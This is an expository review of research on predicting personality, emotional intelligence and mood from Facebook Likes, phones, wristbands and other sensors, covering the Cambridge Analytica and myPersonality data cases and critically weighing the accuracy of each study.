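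*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a model of this kind with human judges. Among 86,220 volunteers, the model's predictions from Likes correlated with their questionnaire scores at .56, averaged over the five traits. Ratings by a Facebook friend correlated with those scores at .49.

The title overstates what this comparison shows. The researchers trained the model to reproduce people's descriptions of themselves, while the friends gave their own opinions on a ten-statement form. If a friend correctly noticed that someone was less agreeable than that person believed, the friend's accuracy score would have dropped.

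Since both studies were done, the things people like on Facebook have changed, and apps can no longer collect data as freely. But the method needs only test scores and some record of behaviour from the same people, and an academic at Kosinski and Stillwell's university soon put it to commercial use.

### Cambridge Analytica

The academic was Aleksandr Kogan, who had already studied Likes and personality. He built a Facebook app with a personality quiz, called thisisyourdigitallife, and founded a company, Global Science Research, to sell the results. His customer was SCL Elections, a British political consultancy that mostly traded as Cambridge Analytica. The most detailed public account of what the two companies did is a letter to Parliament from the British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), which had examined 700 terabytes of seized and volunteered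 material.

About 300,000 people used the app and let it read their Facebook data. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, unless those friends had blocked this in their privacy settings. Facebook estimates that the app collected data about up to 87 million people. Kogan could train a model on the quiz-takers' answers and Likes, then apply it to the Likes of friends who had not taken the quiz.

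Facebook announced restrictions on this kind of access in April 2014, but gave existing apps a grace period. In May, Kogan asked to continue beyond that period for research. Facebook refused because the request broke its terms, but left the app running in the meantime. In June, his company signed the contract with SCL. The first deliveries that autumn covered about 2.1 million American voters, and the total eventually reached about 30 million.

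SCL had already assembled a large database of American voters from electoral rolls and commercial data brokers. It matched Kogan's data to this database by name, date of birth and location. A matched record could contain someone's address, age, voting history, likely party and predicted personality traits. SCL used the combined data to calculate further scores, such as partisanship, and to find clusters of similar people whom a campaign could target with advertisements.

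The ICO found that SCL's analysts mostly used free, widely available software libraries and tried different models until one predicted well, which is ordinary practice. The company claimed in its marketing to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The models had some success with people whose data had been used to train them, but the ICO judged that their accuracy was "likely much lower" for anyone else. Some of SCL's staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were saying in public.

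It is much less clear how the company used Kogan's data and whether it worked. The ICO understood that SCL had used at least some of the data in American political campaigns, and suspected that these included the 2016 presidential election. It could not determine which data, if any, were used in any particular part of a campaign. It concluded that the data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because the data SCL received were about American voters.

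Several newspapers and politicians treated the letter as an acquittal. Byline Times (2020) objected that the letter only answered specific questions from a parliamentary committee, and that people who had followed the affair closely had never made some of the claims it was said to disprove. The objection is fair, but for the same reason the letter doesn't support claims that Cambridge Analytica swung an election. The ICO investigated how companies handled data. It did not measure whether anyone changed their vote, and its files could not have shown this, because that would take experiments on tailored advertising.

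The penalties were mostly for mishandling data. In Britain, Facebook paid £500,000 after dropping its appeal. A court fined SCL Elections £18,000 for failing to comply with an enforcement notice from the ICO, and its director, Alexander Nix, was barred from running a company for seven years. The ICO says it would probably have taken further action against the consultancy if it had not gone out of business. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier order on users' privacy. Facebook also paid $100 million to settle a charge by the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had misled investors about the misuse of users' data.

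Getting the data back was harder than punishing the companies. In April 2017 Nix signed a certificate telling Facebook that SCL had destroyed everything it had received from Kogan. The ICO found that staff had run scripts to delete the data but were confused about how well the deletion had worked. It also found data, apparently from the two companies, stored in personal Gmail accounts and on various servers with little thought to security. Kogan had also shared some of the data, or scores derived from it, with another company and with researchers at two universities.

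### When test data escape

The myPersonality researchers had shared their data too, openly and for academic use. In May 2018 the magazine *New Scientist* reported that for the past four years anyone could have obtained the data. A lecturer with legitimate access had given students a login for a course project, and the login had ended up on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The collection included Big Five scores for about 3 million people. The researchers had removed the names, but many records also contained details such as age, location and Facebook posts, which someone might use to identify the people.

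An exposure like this harms the people in the data, who lose control of answers they gave about their moods and habits and can't change their personality as they would a leaked password. It also affects people who never used the app. Because the scores are attached to posts and Likes, a stranger who obtained the data could train a model to score other people without recruiting volunteers.

The evidence for an exposure of the same kind is weaker in the McHire case of 2025, although it is often described as one. After taking the personality test, Carroll and Curry looked for security flaws in the site. They got into an administrator's account for a test restaurant because its username and password were both 123456. A second flaw then let them open any applicant's record, and judging by how the records were numbered, there were more than 64 million. They reported the problem the same day to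 McDonald's and to Paradox.ai, which makes the chatbot, and the password stopped working within two hours.

It is uncertain whether the records included test answers. Communications of the ACM lists personality tests among the exposed data, but attributes this to news reports. Carroll and Curry list names, contact details, applicants' form entries, such as the shifts they could work, and a digital key that would have let an intruder log in as the applicant and read the chat. They don't mention test answers or scores. Since the chatbot administered the test, an intruder with that key might have been able to see the answers, but nobody has shown this. Paradox.ai, quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), says that the system held chats and not job applications, and that the researchers viewed only five chats containing applicants' information. The company also says that nobody else had used the account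 and that no data appeared online. The 64 million is therefore the number of records that someone could have reached, and there is no evidence that anyone stole them.

Paradox.ai had another security problem at about the same time. Krebs on Security found that in June 2025 malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from the device of a company developer in Vietnam. The stolen data included logins for the accounts of several large employers that used the chatbot, and for the system through which staff signed in to the company's own software. Paradox.ai said that few of the passwords still worked. However, someone had recently offered to sell remote access to the infected device.

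## Prediction studies with phones and wearables

Unlike a quiz, a phone or wristband collects data all day, and since 2011 researchers have tried to use this data to predict the Big Five personality traits. They can predict extraversion modestly well. The other traits are harder to predict, and agreeableness is the hardest. Some of the most impressive early results came from small studies with poorly tested models.

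### Turning signals into features

Raw sensor readings need a lot of processing before they describe a person's behaviour. A phone's GPS receiver, for example, produces a list of coordinates and times. To turn such a list into places, Mønsted and colleagues used only readings at least 500 seconds apart. A civilian GPS reading can be wrong by up to 100 metres, so with more frequent readings someone sitting still might appear to be walking. The researchers treated a person as stationary if their average speed between two readings was at most half a metre per second. They grouped the stationary readings into places and assumed that the place where someone spent most weeknights was home, which let them calculate features such as the share of time each person spent at home.

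In their smartphone study, Stachl and colleagues predicted extraversion partly from the average number of outgoing calls per day. More calls were associated with higher predicted extraversion.

The same study used variation in the length of the phone's nightly idle period as one feature for predicting conscientiousness. Suppose that over five nights one person's phone is idle for between 7 hours 50 minutes and 8 hours 10 minutes each night, and another's for 5, 9, 7, 11 and 8 hours. Both average 8 hours, but the standard deviation is a few minutes for the first person and about two hours for the second. The model would tend to predict higher conscientiousness for the first person.

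A wristband's motion sensor records acceleration, which the maker's software converts into steps. One of the four-hour blocks that Zufferey and colleagues used runs from 10 p.m. on Friday to 2 a.m. on Saturday. The average step count in that block can distinguish a night out from an early bedtime, which a daily total can't.

These features don't include the content of any conversation. The app that Stachl and colleagues used recorded the length of text messages but not the words. It also scrambled phone numbers irreversibly, so the researchers could count someone's contacts without learning who they were.

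### The early phone studies

The first studies were small. Zufferey and colleagues list one that used call records from 39 people and another that used smartphone data from 83. In a third, from 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues used 16 months of call records from 69 people to classify each person as low, middle or high on each of five traits. Their model was right 53 percent of the time on average across the traits. This was 42 percent better than their baseline, which implies that the baseline was right about 37 percent of the time.

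If that result were correct, a phone company could learn something about all five traits from its billing records. Mønsted and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger group, 636 first-year students at the Technical University of Denmark. The students were given phones with software that logged data over 24 months. The researchers also analysed data from 38 people in a small public dataset called Friends and Family.

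They tested their models in two ways. In the first, which followed the 2013 study, they used everyone's data to select the features that correlated most strongly with a trait and to choose the model's settings. This contaminated the evaluation, because the data used to measure accuracy had also been used to make these choices. In the second, they made the choices again in each round of testing, using only that round's training group.

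The table gives the percentage improvement over a baseline that always guesses the most common class.

| Trait | 38 people, contaminated test | 38 people, clean test | 636 students, contaminated test | 636 students, clean test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 35.3 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 16.6 | 4.8 | -2.4 | -1.2 |
| Extraversion | 49.3 | -8.9 | 36.7 | 35.6 |
| Agreeableness | 17.6 | -5.2 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
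| Neuroticism | 37.1 | 12.6 | 5.5 | -0.8 |

On the same 38 people, the contaminated test gave an average improvement of 31 percent and the clean test about 2 percent. The choice of test mattered much less with 636 students. All five traits looked predictable only when the test was contaminated and the sample was small.

Zufferey and colleagues write that, under a rigorous test, de Montjoye's team would have found only extraversion to be predictable. The clean test on 38 people found no effect even for extraversion. This is weak evidence that extraversion can't be predicted, because the error margins were 17 to 20 points either way and the test could easily have missed a real effect. The result for the 636 students is much more informative, because their extraversion was clearly predictable and the other four traits were not.

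Mønsted and colleagues also wondered whether the questionnaire's standard scoring, which reduces 44 answers to five numbers, was losing useful information. They tried several other ways of condensing the answers. Their predictions improved, but still worked mainly for answers related to extraversion. They find this unsurprising because people use phones to contact each other. Their features for extraversion included how many Facebook friends a student had and how many contacts the student made in the first months at university.

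### A study with richer phone data

The features in the Danish study covered calls, texts, location, Facebook connections and physical proximity to other participants. Stachl and colleagues added many others, including app use, music, photos, battery charging and screen activity. They recruited 743 volunteers in three rounds and kept the 624 with enough data. The volunteers each contributed up to 30 days of records, which together contained about 25 million logged events. Each also completed a 300-statement questionnaire, which gave scores for the five traits and for 30 facets, the narrower characteristics that make up a trait, such as sociableness in extraversion.

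The researchers calculated 15,692 features, used 1,821 of them, and tested their models with nested cross-validation, so the problem with the early studies doesn't apply. The table shows the results for their random forests, which are more flexible than their linear models and did better on average.

| Trait | Correlation with questionnaire score | Best-predicted facet | Behaviours linked to higher predicted scores |
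| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | .37 | Sociableness, .40 | More outgoing calls, less regular calling, more use of WhatsApp |
| Conscientiousness | .31 | Love of order, .31 | Earlier first and last use of the phone, steadier nights, more use of weather apps and timers |
| Openness | .29 | Openness to aesthetics, .29 | More photos, less use of sports news apps |
| Emotional stability | Not significantly better than the baseline | Self-consciousness, .32 | None for the trait as a whole |
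| Agreeableness | .05, not significantly better than the baseline | None | None |

The study's abstract reports median correlations of .37 for the best-predicted broad trait and .40 for the best-predicted facet, each taken over repeated rounds of testing. Correlations for the three broad traits that the models could predict averaged about .32. For the other two, predictions from phone data were not reliably better than guessing the average score.

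The models did better than the baseline on 57 percent of the traits and facets. These included carefreeness and self-consciousness, two facets of emotional stability, but not emotional stability as a whole. This could happen if a trait combines some characteristics that affect phone use with others that don't.

The researchers refitted the models with every combination of six kinds of behaviour to find out which data mattered. Calls and messages contributed most on average, followed by app use and the difference between daytime and nighttime activity. Music contributed almost nothing, and movement between places contributed nothing. A person's location history can still reveal a lot about where they live and whom they visit, even if it is of little use for predicting a questionnaire score.

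*Personality Trait Inference Via Mobile Phone Sensors*, a study of students, found movement more useful. Extraversion was again the best-predicted trait. The main features were time spent stationary and time spent driving, running or cycling. But the study sorted people into classes, so its results can't be compared directly with correlations, and motion sensors measure something different from a list of places.

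Some of the features that Stachl and colleagues found useful are local. An app for public transport in Munich was among the five strongest predictors of sense of duty, and a German football news app was among the five strongest for one facet of openness. The researchers warn against generalising from such examples. A model that depends on these apps would need retraining for people in another city or country. *Modeling Personality vs. Modeling Personalidad* (2019), an analysis of phone data from five countries, also suggests that culture affects these models.

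Stachl and colleagues call their results a conservative estimate. They expect that someone who could read messages, use the microphone, or collect data for longer would "almost certainly" predict personality more accurately. That seems likely for messages, which often contain people's opinions and feelings, but their study did not test it.

### What the phone studies show together

*Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, Elhai and Montag, 2023) pooled 21 studies published up to early 2022. The average correlation was .35 for extraversion and between .23 and .25 for the other traits. By the arithmetic used earlier, a correlation of .35 explains about 12 percent of the variance and places 61 percent of people on the correct side of the average. A correlation of .25 explains about 6 percent and places 58 percent correctly.

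For every trait except neuroticism, combining many features worked better than using a single one. Call and text logs were especially useful for predicting extraversion, as in the Danish and German studies.

The pooled figures are probably somewhat too high. When a study included several models, Marengo and colleagues used the result of the best one. When a study reported only correlations between single features and traits, they used the strongest, which chance tends to inflate. They also ignored whether correlations were positive or negative, so chance results in opposite directions could not cancel out. However, they counted a result as zero if it was reported only as non-significant, without a number, which lowers the averages.

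Agreeableness shows how much this may matter. Its pooled correlation is at least .23, but Stachl and colleagues found a correlation of .05 with a large sample and a clean test, and Mønsted and colleagues predicted it no better than their baseline. For this trait, the two large studies seem more trustworthy than the pooled correlation.

*Sensing Behavioral Change over Time* (Wang, Harari and colleagues, 2018) used features describing how much each person's behaviour varied. Its correlations ranged from .32 for openness among iPhone users to .69 for extraversion among Android users. A correlation of .69 explains nearly half the variance, compared with 14 percent for the best trait in the study by Stachl and colleagues. Variability may well be informative, but Stachl and colleagues also used many features of that kind, and their correlations were much lower. Until someone repeats the result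 on new people, .35 is a safer estimate for extraversion.

Phone data does not clearly predict personality better or worse than social media data. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality via Facebook Data Mining* pooled studies of Facebook data and found an average correlation of .33. It concludes that predictions from such data are feasible for groups but not yet for individuals.

### Wristbands

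A wristband records its wearer's movements and heartbeat but not their calls or messages, so it captures less about their social life than a phone does. Zufferey and colleagues gave Fitbit wristbands to 230 students from two Swiss universities, collected data from May to September 2020, and kept the 204 students who wore the device at least half the time. The ground truth came from a 240-statement questionnaire, so measurement error should be smaller than in studies that use short tests.

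The researchers held out one student at a time, chose the features and settings using the others, and predicted whether the held-out student was in the bottom, middle or top third on each trait. The model was right for 52 percent of the students on extraversion, 50 percent on neuroticism and 45 percent on openness, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Its results for conscientiousness (39 percent) and agreeableness (35 percent) were not significantly better than guessing.

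For neuroticism, the sensor data added little to what gender alone could predict. One of the features was gender, which Fitbit users enter in their profiles, and women on average score higher on neuroticism. A model that used only gender was right 48 percent of the time. Adding all the sensor data improved accuracy by two percentage points, which means about four more students were classified correctly. Without gender, the sensor data gave 47 percent accuracy.

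Zufferey and colleagues reply that the sensor model is more dependable because people can lie about their gender much more easily than about their steps. This is a fair point about uncooperative users. But if men and women differ in their steps, sleep or heart rate, the sensor model may partly be detecting gender, even when gender is removed from the list of features.

The extraversion result is easier to believe, partly because the useful features make sense. More extraverted students took more steps late on Thursday and Friday nights and on Monday evenings, and recorded a wider range of activities. With step counts alone, the model was still right for 47 percent of the students. The timing of movement was much more informative than the amount. When the researchers replaced the detailed step and heart-rate data with daily figures and removed gender, accuracy for extraversion fell to 33 percent,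 the same as guessing, and neuroticism and openness were no longer predictable.

For openness, the model depended on heart rate, and accuracy fell from 45 to 35 percent without it. Several of the most informative features were variations in heart rate on Thursday and Friday, mostly in the daytime. The researchers suggest that open people may visit museums and galleries then, since these are often closed early in the week. This explanation sounds invented after the fact. The model had over 300 features, an average and a variation for steps, heart rate, sleep and activity in each of 42 weekly time blocks, so some would have stood out by chance. The clean test makes the 45 percent credible, but it doesn't support the museum explanation.

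Neither wristbands nor phones are clearly better overall for predicting personality. Zufferey and colleagues say that wristband data are more helpful than phone data for sorting people into thirds, because their improvement for extraversion was 58 percent, compared with 36 percent in the Danish study. But the two studies used different baselines and different people. The best result in the German phone study is equivalent to placing about 44 percent of people in the correct third. The wristband model placed 52 percent correctly, but with only 204 students, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the difference may be mostly chance. The German researchers could also predict conscientiousness, which the wristband model could not.

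At the end of the study, the students rated how precisely they thought someone could infer personality from their Fitbit data. Forty-seven percent answered "not at all" or "slightly", 34 percent "moderately", and 19 percent "very" or "extremely". The paper's introduction says the first group thought such inference was impossible, which is wrong for those who answered "slightly". Their answer is also a reasonable description of the model's performance.

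If accurate inference of personality were possible, 36 percent of the students would be very or extremely worried and another 26 percent moderately worried. They were far more concerned about someone inferring their personality than their religion or sexual orientation. They knew what the study was about, which may have made personality seem more important to them.

### Office workers and incomplete data

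Most of these volunteers were young, and many were students. In *Jointly Predicting Job Performance, Personality, Cognitive Ability, Affect, and Well-Being* (2020), Robles-Granda, Lin and colleagues studied 757 information workers at organisations across the United States. Each had a Garmin wristband, a phone app and four Bluetooth beacons. They kept one beacon at home and one at the office and carried the other two, so the researchers could work out when someone was at home or near their desk. The researchers also used Facebook data.

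From these sources they calculated 927 features and tried to predict 19 attributes. These included the Big Five, anxiety, vocabulary, alcohol and tobacco use, sleep quality, and behaviour that harms an employer or colleagues. An employer might be tempted by a system that predicts such things, and an employee might not want to wear the wristband as a result. However, the researchers measured job performance by asking workers about their own work, which is not the same as a manager's assessment.

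Real sensor data have many gaps because people forget to charge their devices, leave them at home or turn off an app. The gaps also differ from one person to the next. Robles-Granda and colleagues argue that earlier studies were too optimistic because they used carefully cleaned data from similar people. The researchers kept the incomplete records, estimated missing values and combined several kinds of model. Overfitting was a serious risk because there were more features than people, so they used cross-validation for choosing features as well as for testing.

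They report that their system predicted the 19 attributes better than the baselines on incomplete data. This suggests that the attributes can still be predicted to some extent when data are missing. But beating a baseline doesn't require much accuracy, as the wristband study shows, and a combined result for 19 attributes doesn't establish that the system predicted agreeableness accurately.

Luong and Aledavood later used data from 592 of the same project's workers, as well as American students and Finnish psychiatric patients and healthy volunteers. In *Quantifying the Persistence of Daily Routines* (2026), they sorted about 153,000 days from 1,086 people into eight types, based on sleep, movement and use of devices. One type was an ordinary working day, and others resembled weekends or holidays. On average, a person's two most common types covered 58 percent of their days. People's mixes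 of day types also stayed fairly stable. In each group, a person's mix in the second half of the study was more like their own mix in the first half than like other people's.

This is a kind of behavioural fingerprint, but its stability had little to do with personality. Among the workers and the Finnish participants, conscientiousness was the only trait significantly linked to how stable someone's mix was, and the link was weak. Unexpectedly, more conscientious people had slightly less stable routines. For these two groups, age, gender and all five traits together explained only about 11 percent of the differences in stability. Among the students, no trait was significantly linked to stability.

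A conscientious person might still go to bed at a regular time, as the German phone data suggest, while their mix of working days, trips and days off changes. More generally, behaviour can be distinctive without revealing much about a person's traits. Luong and Aledavood warn that someone could use stable routines to link records of the same person in different datasets, even after names are removed. They did not test how often this would work.

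### Profiles written by language models

The studies described so far all predicted attributes that the researchers had chosen in advance. *SensorPersona* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a large language model to write an open-ended profile from phone data. A profile might include statements that someone often travels across borders, is sensitive to prices, or is introverted and likes to stay at home at weekends. The purpose is to give AI assistants better information about their users.

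The system first turns sensor readings into text. A small neural network classifies the phone as moving or still, and Google Maps supplies the names of places within 100 metres. Other software transcribes speech, estimates the speaker's emotional tone, and uses a voiceprint to distinguish the phone's owner from other people. To shorten the text, the system merges similar consecutive moments, such as three hours at the same desk, but keeps what people said.

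Next, a language model divides this record into timestamped episodes, such as a commute or a conversation. It then looks for patterns across many episodes and writes statements about the person, listing the episodes that support each one.

The last stage keeps the profile up to date. The system groups similar statements, and a language model checks whether a new statement repeats an old one, contradicts it or is unrelated. Each statement also has a weight:

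weight = number of supporting episodes × e^(−days since the latest episode / 30).

A statement with ten supporting episodes, the latest today, has a weight of 10. After 30 days without another episode, the weight falls to 3.7. One new episode then raises it to 11. This lets the system set aside a habit that someone drops over a holiday and recover it quickly when they return to work.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 people aged 18 to 63, using 1,580 hours of recordings made over periods of up to three months. The participants then wrote descriptions of themselves, which served as the ground truth. A language model judged what share of each participant's statements matched something in the system's profile. This share, called recall, was up to 31.4 percent higher for the system than for other methods that the researchers adapted for the task.

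Recall can't be compared with the correlations in the phone studies. A correlation depends on how well a model ranks different people, while recall measures how much of one person's self-description appears in the system's list. If someone writes ten statements about themselves and the system matches six, recall is 60 percent. A system that gave everyone the same list of common habits, such as eating out with friends and sleeping late on Sundays, might match several of those statements too, and so have respectable recall without being able to tell any two people apart. By contrast, a model that predicted the same extraversion score for everyone would show no correlation.

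The participants also chose what to include, and the researchers' guide suggested topics such as physical routines and interaction patterns, which a phone can record fairly directly. Detecting that someone crosses a border every week is much easier than estimating how neurotic they are. A longer profile also has more chances to match, so the researchers measured precision as well, which is the share of the system's statements that a language model judged accurate. However, a statement that is true of nearly everyone would count as accurate.

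Participants rated the profiles 4.35 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.70 for a rival method. The average was 4.53 among the eight people with more than 100 hours of data. Some participants gave high ratings to profiles with low measured precision. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the profiles included true things people had not noticed about themselves.

That may be right in some cases, since self-descriptions are never complete. But people also tend to accept vague or flattering descriptions as accurate, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. The participants rated whether the statements felt personal to them, which helps a little. A better check would be to show people both their own profile and someone else's, without telling them which was which.

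The system's access to speech also matters. If someone tells a friend that they hate parties, a profile that calls them introverted is based more on the conversation than on the motion sensor. So the results give little idea of what the same system could infer from a Fitbit account or a call log. Still, processing a day of data cost less than a dollar at the prices of one of the models tested, and the method did not require training a model on questionnaire scores.

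### When an explanation goes beyond the data

Language models are good at producing plausible explanations, even when the data don't support them. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens with sensor data. They searched records from three groups of American students for days when a student's activity, sleep or mood was well below their recent average. They then asked three small language models what might have caused each drop, and collected 14,922 explanations.

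Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each explanation for 16 kinds of unsupported claim, such as naming a cause without evidence or inferring a psychological state that the data didn't show. With an ordinary request for an explanation, the average was slightly more than two problems out of 16. That average makes the other problems look rarer than they were, because it includes four checks on the timing of events, which the models almost never got wrong. The three checks on causes found a problem 30 to 39 percent of the time, depending on the group of students.

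A typical failure was to describe a quiet day correctly and then attribute it to stress or fatigue. The student might have been stressed, but rain, a long film or a phone left on a desk could equally explain a low step count.

More data did not reliably help. In one group, adding phone use, conversations and class deadlines left the average almost unchanged. In the other two groups, the average fell, though not steadily. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra details can help a model produce a convincing explanation without showing that it is true. For example, an approaching deadline makes stress seem a more likely explanation, even if the student finished the assignment a week ago.

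Instructions to stay within the evidence worked better, reducing the average number of problems by 37 to 42 percent. The reduction was about 60 percent for GPT-5-nano but only 6 to 18 percent for a Qwen model. The instructions slightly increased unsupported claims in a few conditions where a Llama model had made very few.

These models were small, and larger ones may make fewer errors. The judge was also imperfect. When two of the researchers checked 100 explanations, they agreed only 75 percent of the time on whether an explanation had any problem. The study looked at unusual days, not lasting traits, so its error rates don't apply directly to SensorPersona.

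The same kind of mistake could easily enter a profile, though. SensorPersona attaches supporting episodes to its statements, so someone can look up what a claim is based on. But it adds a physical habit only after the habit appears repeatedly in the data, while it can add a psychological characteristic with less repetition. This makes sense when someone states a preference aloud. When the model has to guess at a motive or feeling, it would be safer to require more evidence than for a habit.

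## Attempts to measure emotional intelligence and emotion with sensors

Researchers have tried to estimate emotional intelligence from sensor data far less often than the Big Five, and most of the impressive results come from small studies or unreliable tests. A much larger literature covers the separate task of detecting emotions as people feel them, which has proved difficult in everyday life.

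### The radar study

In *Multimodal prediction of trait emotional intelligence*, Prajapati, Guha and Routray (2021) tried to predict emotional intelligence from how people's hearts and breathing respond to emotions, which they believe no one had done before. They wanted to find students at risk of mental health problems without relying on a questionnaire, because people can fake their answers.

The ground truth still had to come from a questionnaire. Fifty students at an Indian technical institute rated themselves from 1 to 5 on 33 statements that measured trait emotional intelligence.

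Each student then sat in front of a monitor and a small radar sensor of a type made for cars. The radar detects tiny chest movements without touching the person, and software can work out breathing and heartbeat from them. It is most accurate at 0.6 to 1 metre. On five separate days, the student watched a minute of cattle grazing, which served as a resting period, and then a film clip chosen to produce joy, disgust, sadness, anger or fear.

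The researchers calculated each student's heart rate, the variation in time between heartbeats, the depth of each breath, and how long the student took to breathe in and out. For each measure, they used both the value during the clip and the change from the resting period. If a student's heart rate was 76 while watching the cattle and 83 during the clip, they used 83 and +7.

Finally, they split the students into high and low scorers at the median, trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart, and tested it with five-fold cross-validation. The best version used only heart measurements and classified 84 percent of the students correctly, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

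That is about 42 students out of 50, so the margin of error runs from roughly 71 to 92 percent. The result also comes from the best of 18 versions, whose F1 scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.85. Picking the best version can't explain the whole result, because the best of 18 random guessers would be right only about 63 percent of the time. But the results were unstable. Adding breathing data to the best version lowered its F1 score from 0.85 to 0.79.

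The accuracy is also suspiciously high given the questionnaire's limited reliability. Prajapati and colleagues cite a correlation of .78 between people's scores two weeks apart. By the arithmetic used earlier for type tests, only about 78 percent of people would score on the same side of the median both times. Even a perfect measure of the underlying trait would agree with the questionnaire for only about 84 percent of people. Taken at face value, the result means that a few minutes of heartbeat data measure trait emotional intelligence perfectly. The true accuracy is much more likely to be lower.

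The correlations behind the classifier are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers compared 66 body measurements with the total score and four subscores, which makes 330 correlations. Twenty-nine were significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about 17. When the researchers compared men and women, they used a much stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons, but they didn't apply it to these correlations. By my calculation, only one correlation with the total score would have passed: high scorers' heartbeats became less variable during the joyful clip (r = -.54).

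The data also have problems. The paper reports no missing data, but its tables include only 38 to 49 students for each body measurement. The radar took a reading every 50 milliseconds, but the variation it had to measure between heartbeats averaged around 55 milliseconds. Software can estimate the time of a beat that falls between two readings, but this leaves little room for error.

The researchers published their data, but nobody appears to have repeated the study on new people. The study is also vulnerable to faking, because the classifier learned to reproduce self-ratings, including any flattering ones.

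Even if the method works, it needs someone to sit within a metre of a radar and watch particular films. A leaked log of heart rates would not show what the person was watching or feeling at the time.

### Eyes, voices and handwriting

Prajapati and colleagues mention an earlier system from IIT Delhi and IBM that estimated emotional intelligence from speech and text. It used pauses and response times in interview answers, along with personality scores calculated from people's words, and was 67 percent accurate.

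Later studies tried eye movements. The 2023 study *AI for Psychometrics* tracked the eyes of 218 adults while they looked at angry, fearful, happy and neutral faces. The researchers tested seven algorithms against two self-report questionnaires. When they split people at the median score, accuracy was only slightly above 50 percent.

Reported accuracy is much higher, often around 80 percent, for separating the lowest or highest fifth from everyone else. But always guessing the larger group is also right about 80 percent of the time, and many of the models seem to have done this. For the lowest fifth on well-being, five algorithms all had an accuracy of 81.4 percent. Some results for the highest fifth reached about 90 percent, but tied questionnaire scores can make that group smaller than a fifth, which also makes always guessing the larger group more accurate.

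In *Emotional intelligence and individuals' viewing behaviour of human faces*, Al-Samarraie, Sarsam and Alzahrani (2023) report predicting students' emotional profiles from their eye movements with 94.97 percent accuracy. The 154 students were divided into three profiles, according to whether self-control, emotionality or sociability stood out in their questionnaire answers. Before testing, however, the researchers ran a first classifier on the data and removed every case it got wrong as an outlier. This contaminated the evaluation, because only the cases that were easy to classify remained.

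The reported overall accuracy also conflicts with the paper's results for each group, because it can't be higher than the accuracy in the best group. The same model was right for 78.9 percent of cases in the self-control group, 72.5 percent in the emotionality group and 84.3 percent in the sociability group.

In *Predict the writer's trait emotional intelligence from reproduced calligraphy* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), 191 people copied Chinese characters with a pen. A model's predictions from the handwriting correlated at .73 with their trait emotional intelligence scores, compared with .145 for human judges. Each person wrote about 256 characters. If the researchers trained the model on some of a person's characters and tested it on others, it could recognise the handwriting and repeat that person's score, so the .73 would mean almost nothing. The result would be remarkable if all the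 test characters came from people whose writing was not in the training data.

Of these results, I would trust the near-chance accuracy at the median split most. The eye-tracking study that produced it was the largest, and the split made the two groups equal in size, so a model could not improve its accuracy simply by predicting the larger group more often.

There may still be a link between emotional traits and body signals. *Are You Really Empathic?* (2025) reports that physiological signals varied more in listeners with higher trait empathy, which is a narrower characteristic than emotional intelligence. But predicting individuals' Big Five traits from wearable sensors and camera glasses was less successful in *egoEMOTION* (2025). In one session, heart, skin and breathing signals gave average F1 scores of 0.42 to 0.51, below the 0.52 from random guessing. Heart signals reached 0.60 in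 another session.

### Detecting emotions as they happen

An emotion may last only minutes, so researchers need ground truth from the same moment as the sensor data. They usually get it by prompting people on their phones several times a day to report how they feel.

*EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 282 students at a Korean university between 2020 and 2022. Each student wore a Fitbit and installed a logging app on their own phone for about four weeks, and a few took part in more than one year. They typically answered questions around seven times a day, giving 53,139 answers in total.

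The researchers used sensor data from before each answer to predict whether the student would report high or low values on four scales: how pleasant, activated and stressed they felt, and how much something was disturbing what they were doing. The models didn't use the student's earlier answers.

They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen "high" moment above a randomly chosen "low" one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. The last column of the table converts the average into rough accuracy, assuming high and low moments are equally common and the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width.

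| What the model had to predict | Average AUROC | AUROC for stress | Approximate average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later moods of students it had trained on | 0.598 | 0.627 | 57% |
| Moods of new students in the same year | 0.568 | 0.554 | 55% |
| Moods of students in a different year | 0.542 | 0.525 | 53% |

These results are weak, and probably slightly inflated because each comes from the best of many models. The last row also doesn't isolate the effect of time, since the devices, questions and people changed between years. Among the more specific emotions that the researchers asked about in 2022, anger was the easiest to predict (AUROC 0.673) and feeling depressed was the hardest (0.548) for students whose data the model had already been trained on.

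The model in the first row was trained on data from all the students together. *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (Balliu, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) fitted a separate model to each person. The researchers followed 183 American students with symptoms of depression for up to 40 weeks, recording their location, screen use, calls and texts. The students regularly took a test of depression severity, which changes over weeks, more slowly than the moods in the Korean study. The researchers trained each model on the first 70 percent of a student's scores and used it to predict the rest.

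A single model that used phone data to predict depression in all the students had an R² below 5 percent, while the personal models had an R² of 37 to 66 percent. When the shared model started from each student's usual level of depression, its R² rose to between 30 and 46 percent. Much of the personal models' advantage therefore came from knowing how depressed each student usually was, which researchers could learn from a few questionnaires without any phone data.

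The higher personal figures should also be treated with caution because they depend on how the researchers filled in the days between tests, which students took about every ten days. The 66 percent is for predicting a smooth curve drawn through the scores. When the researchers instead assumed that each score stayed the same until the next test, which leaves more abrupt changes to predict, R² was 37 percent.

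Personal models can still learn something that a shared model can't, because the same behaviour may mean different things for different people. For one student, visiting more places in a day correlated strongly with lower depression (r = -.65). Spreading time more evenly across places correlated with higher depression for one student (r = .40) and lower depression for another (r = -.59). Across all students, the strongest correlation between any phone measurement and depression was only .07.

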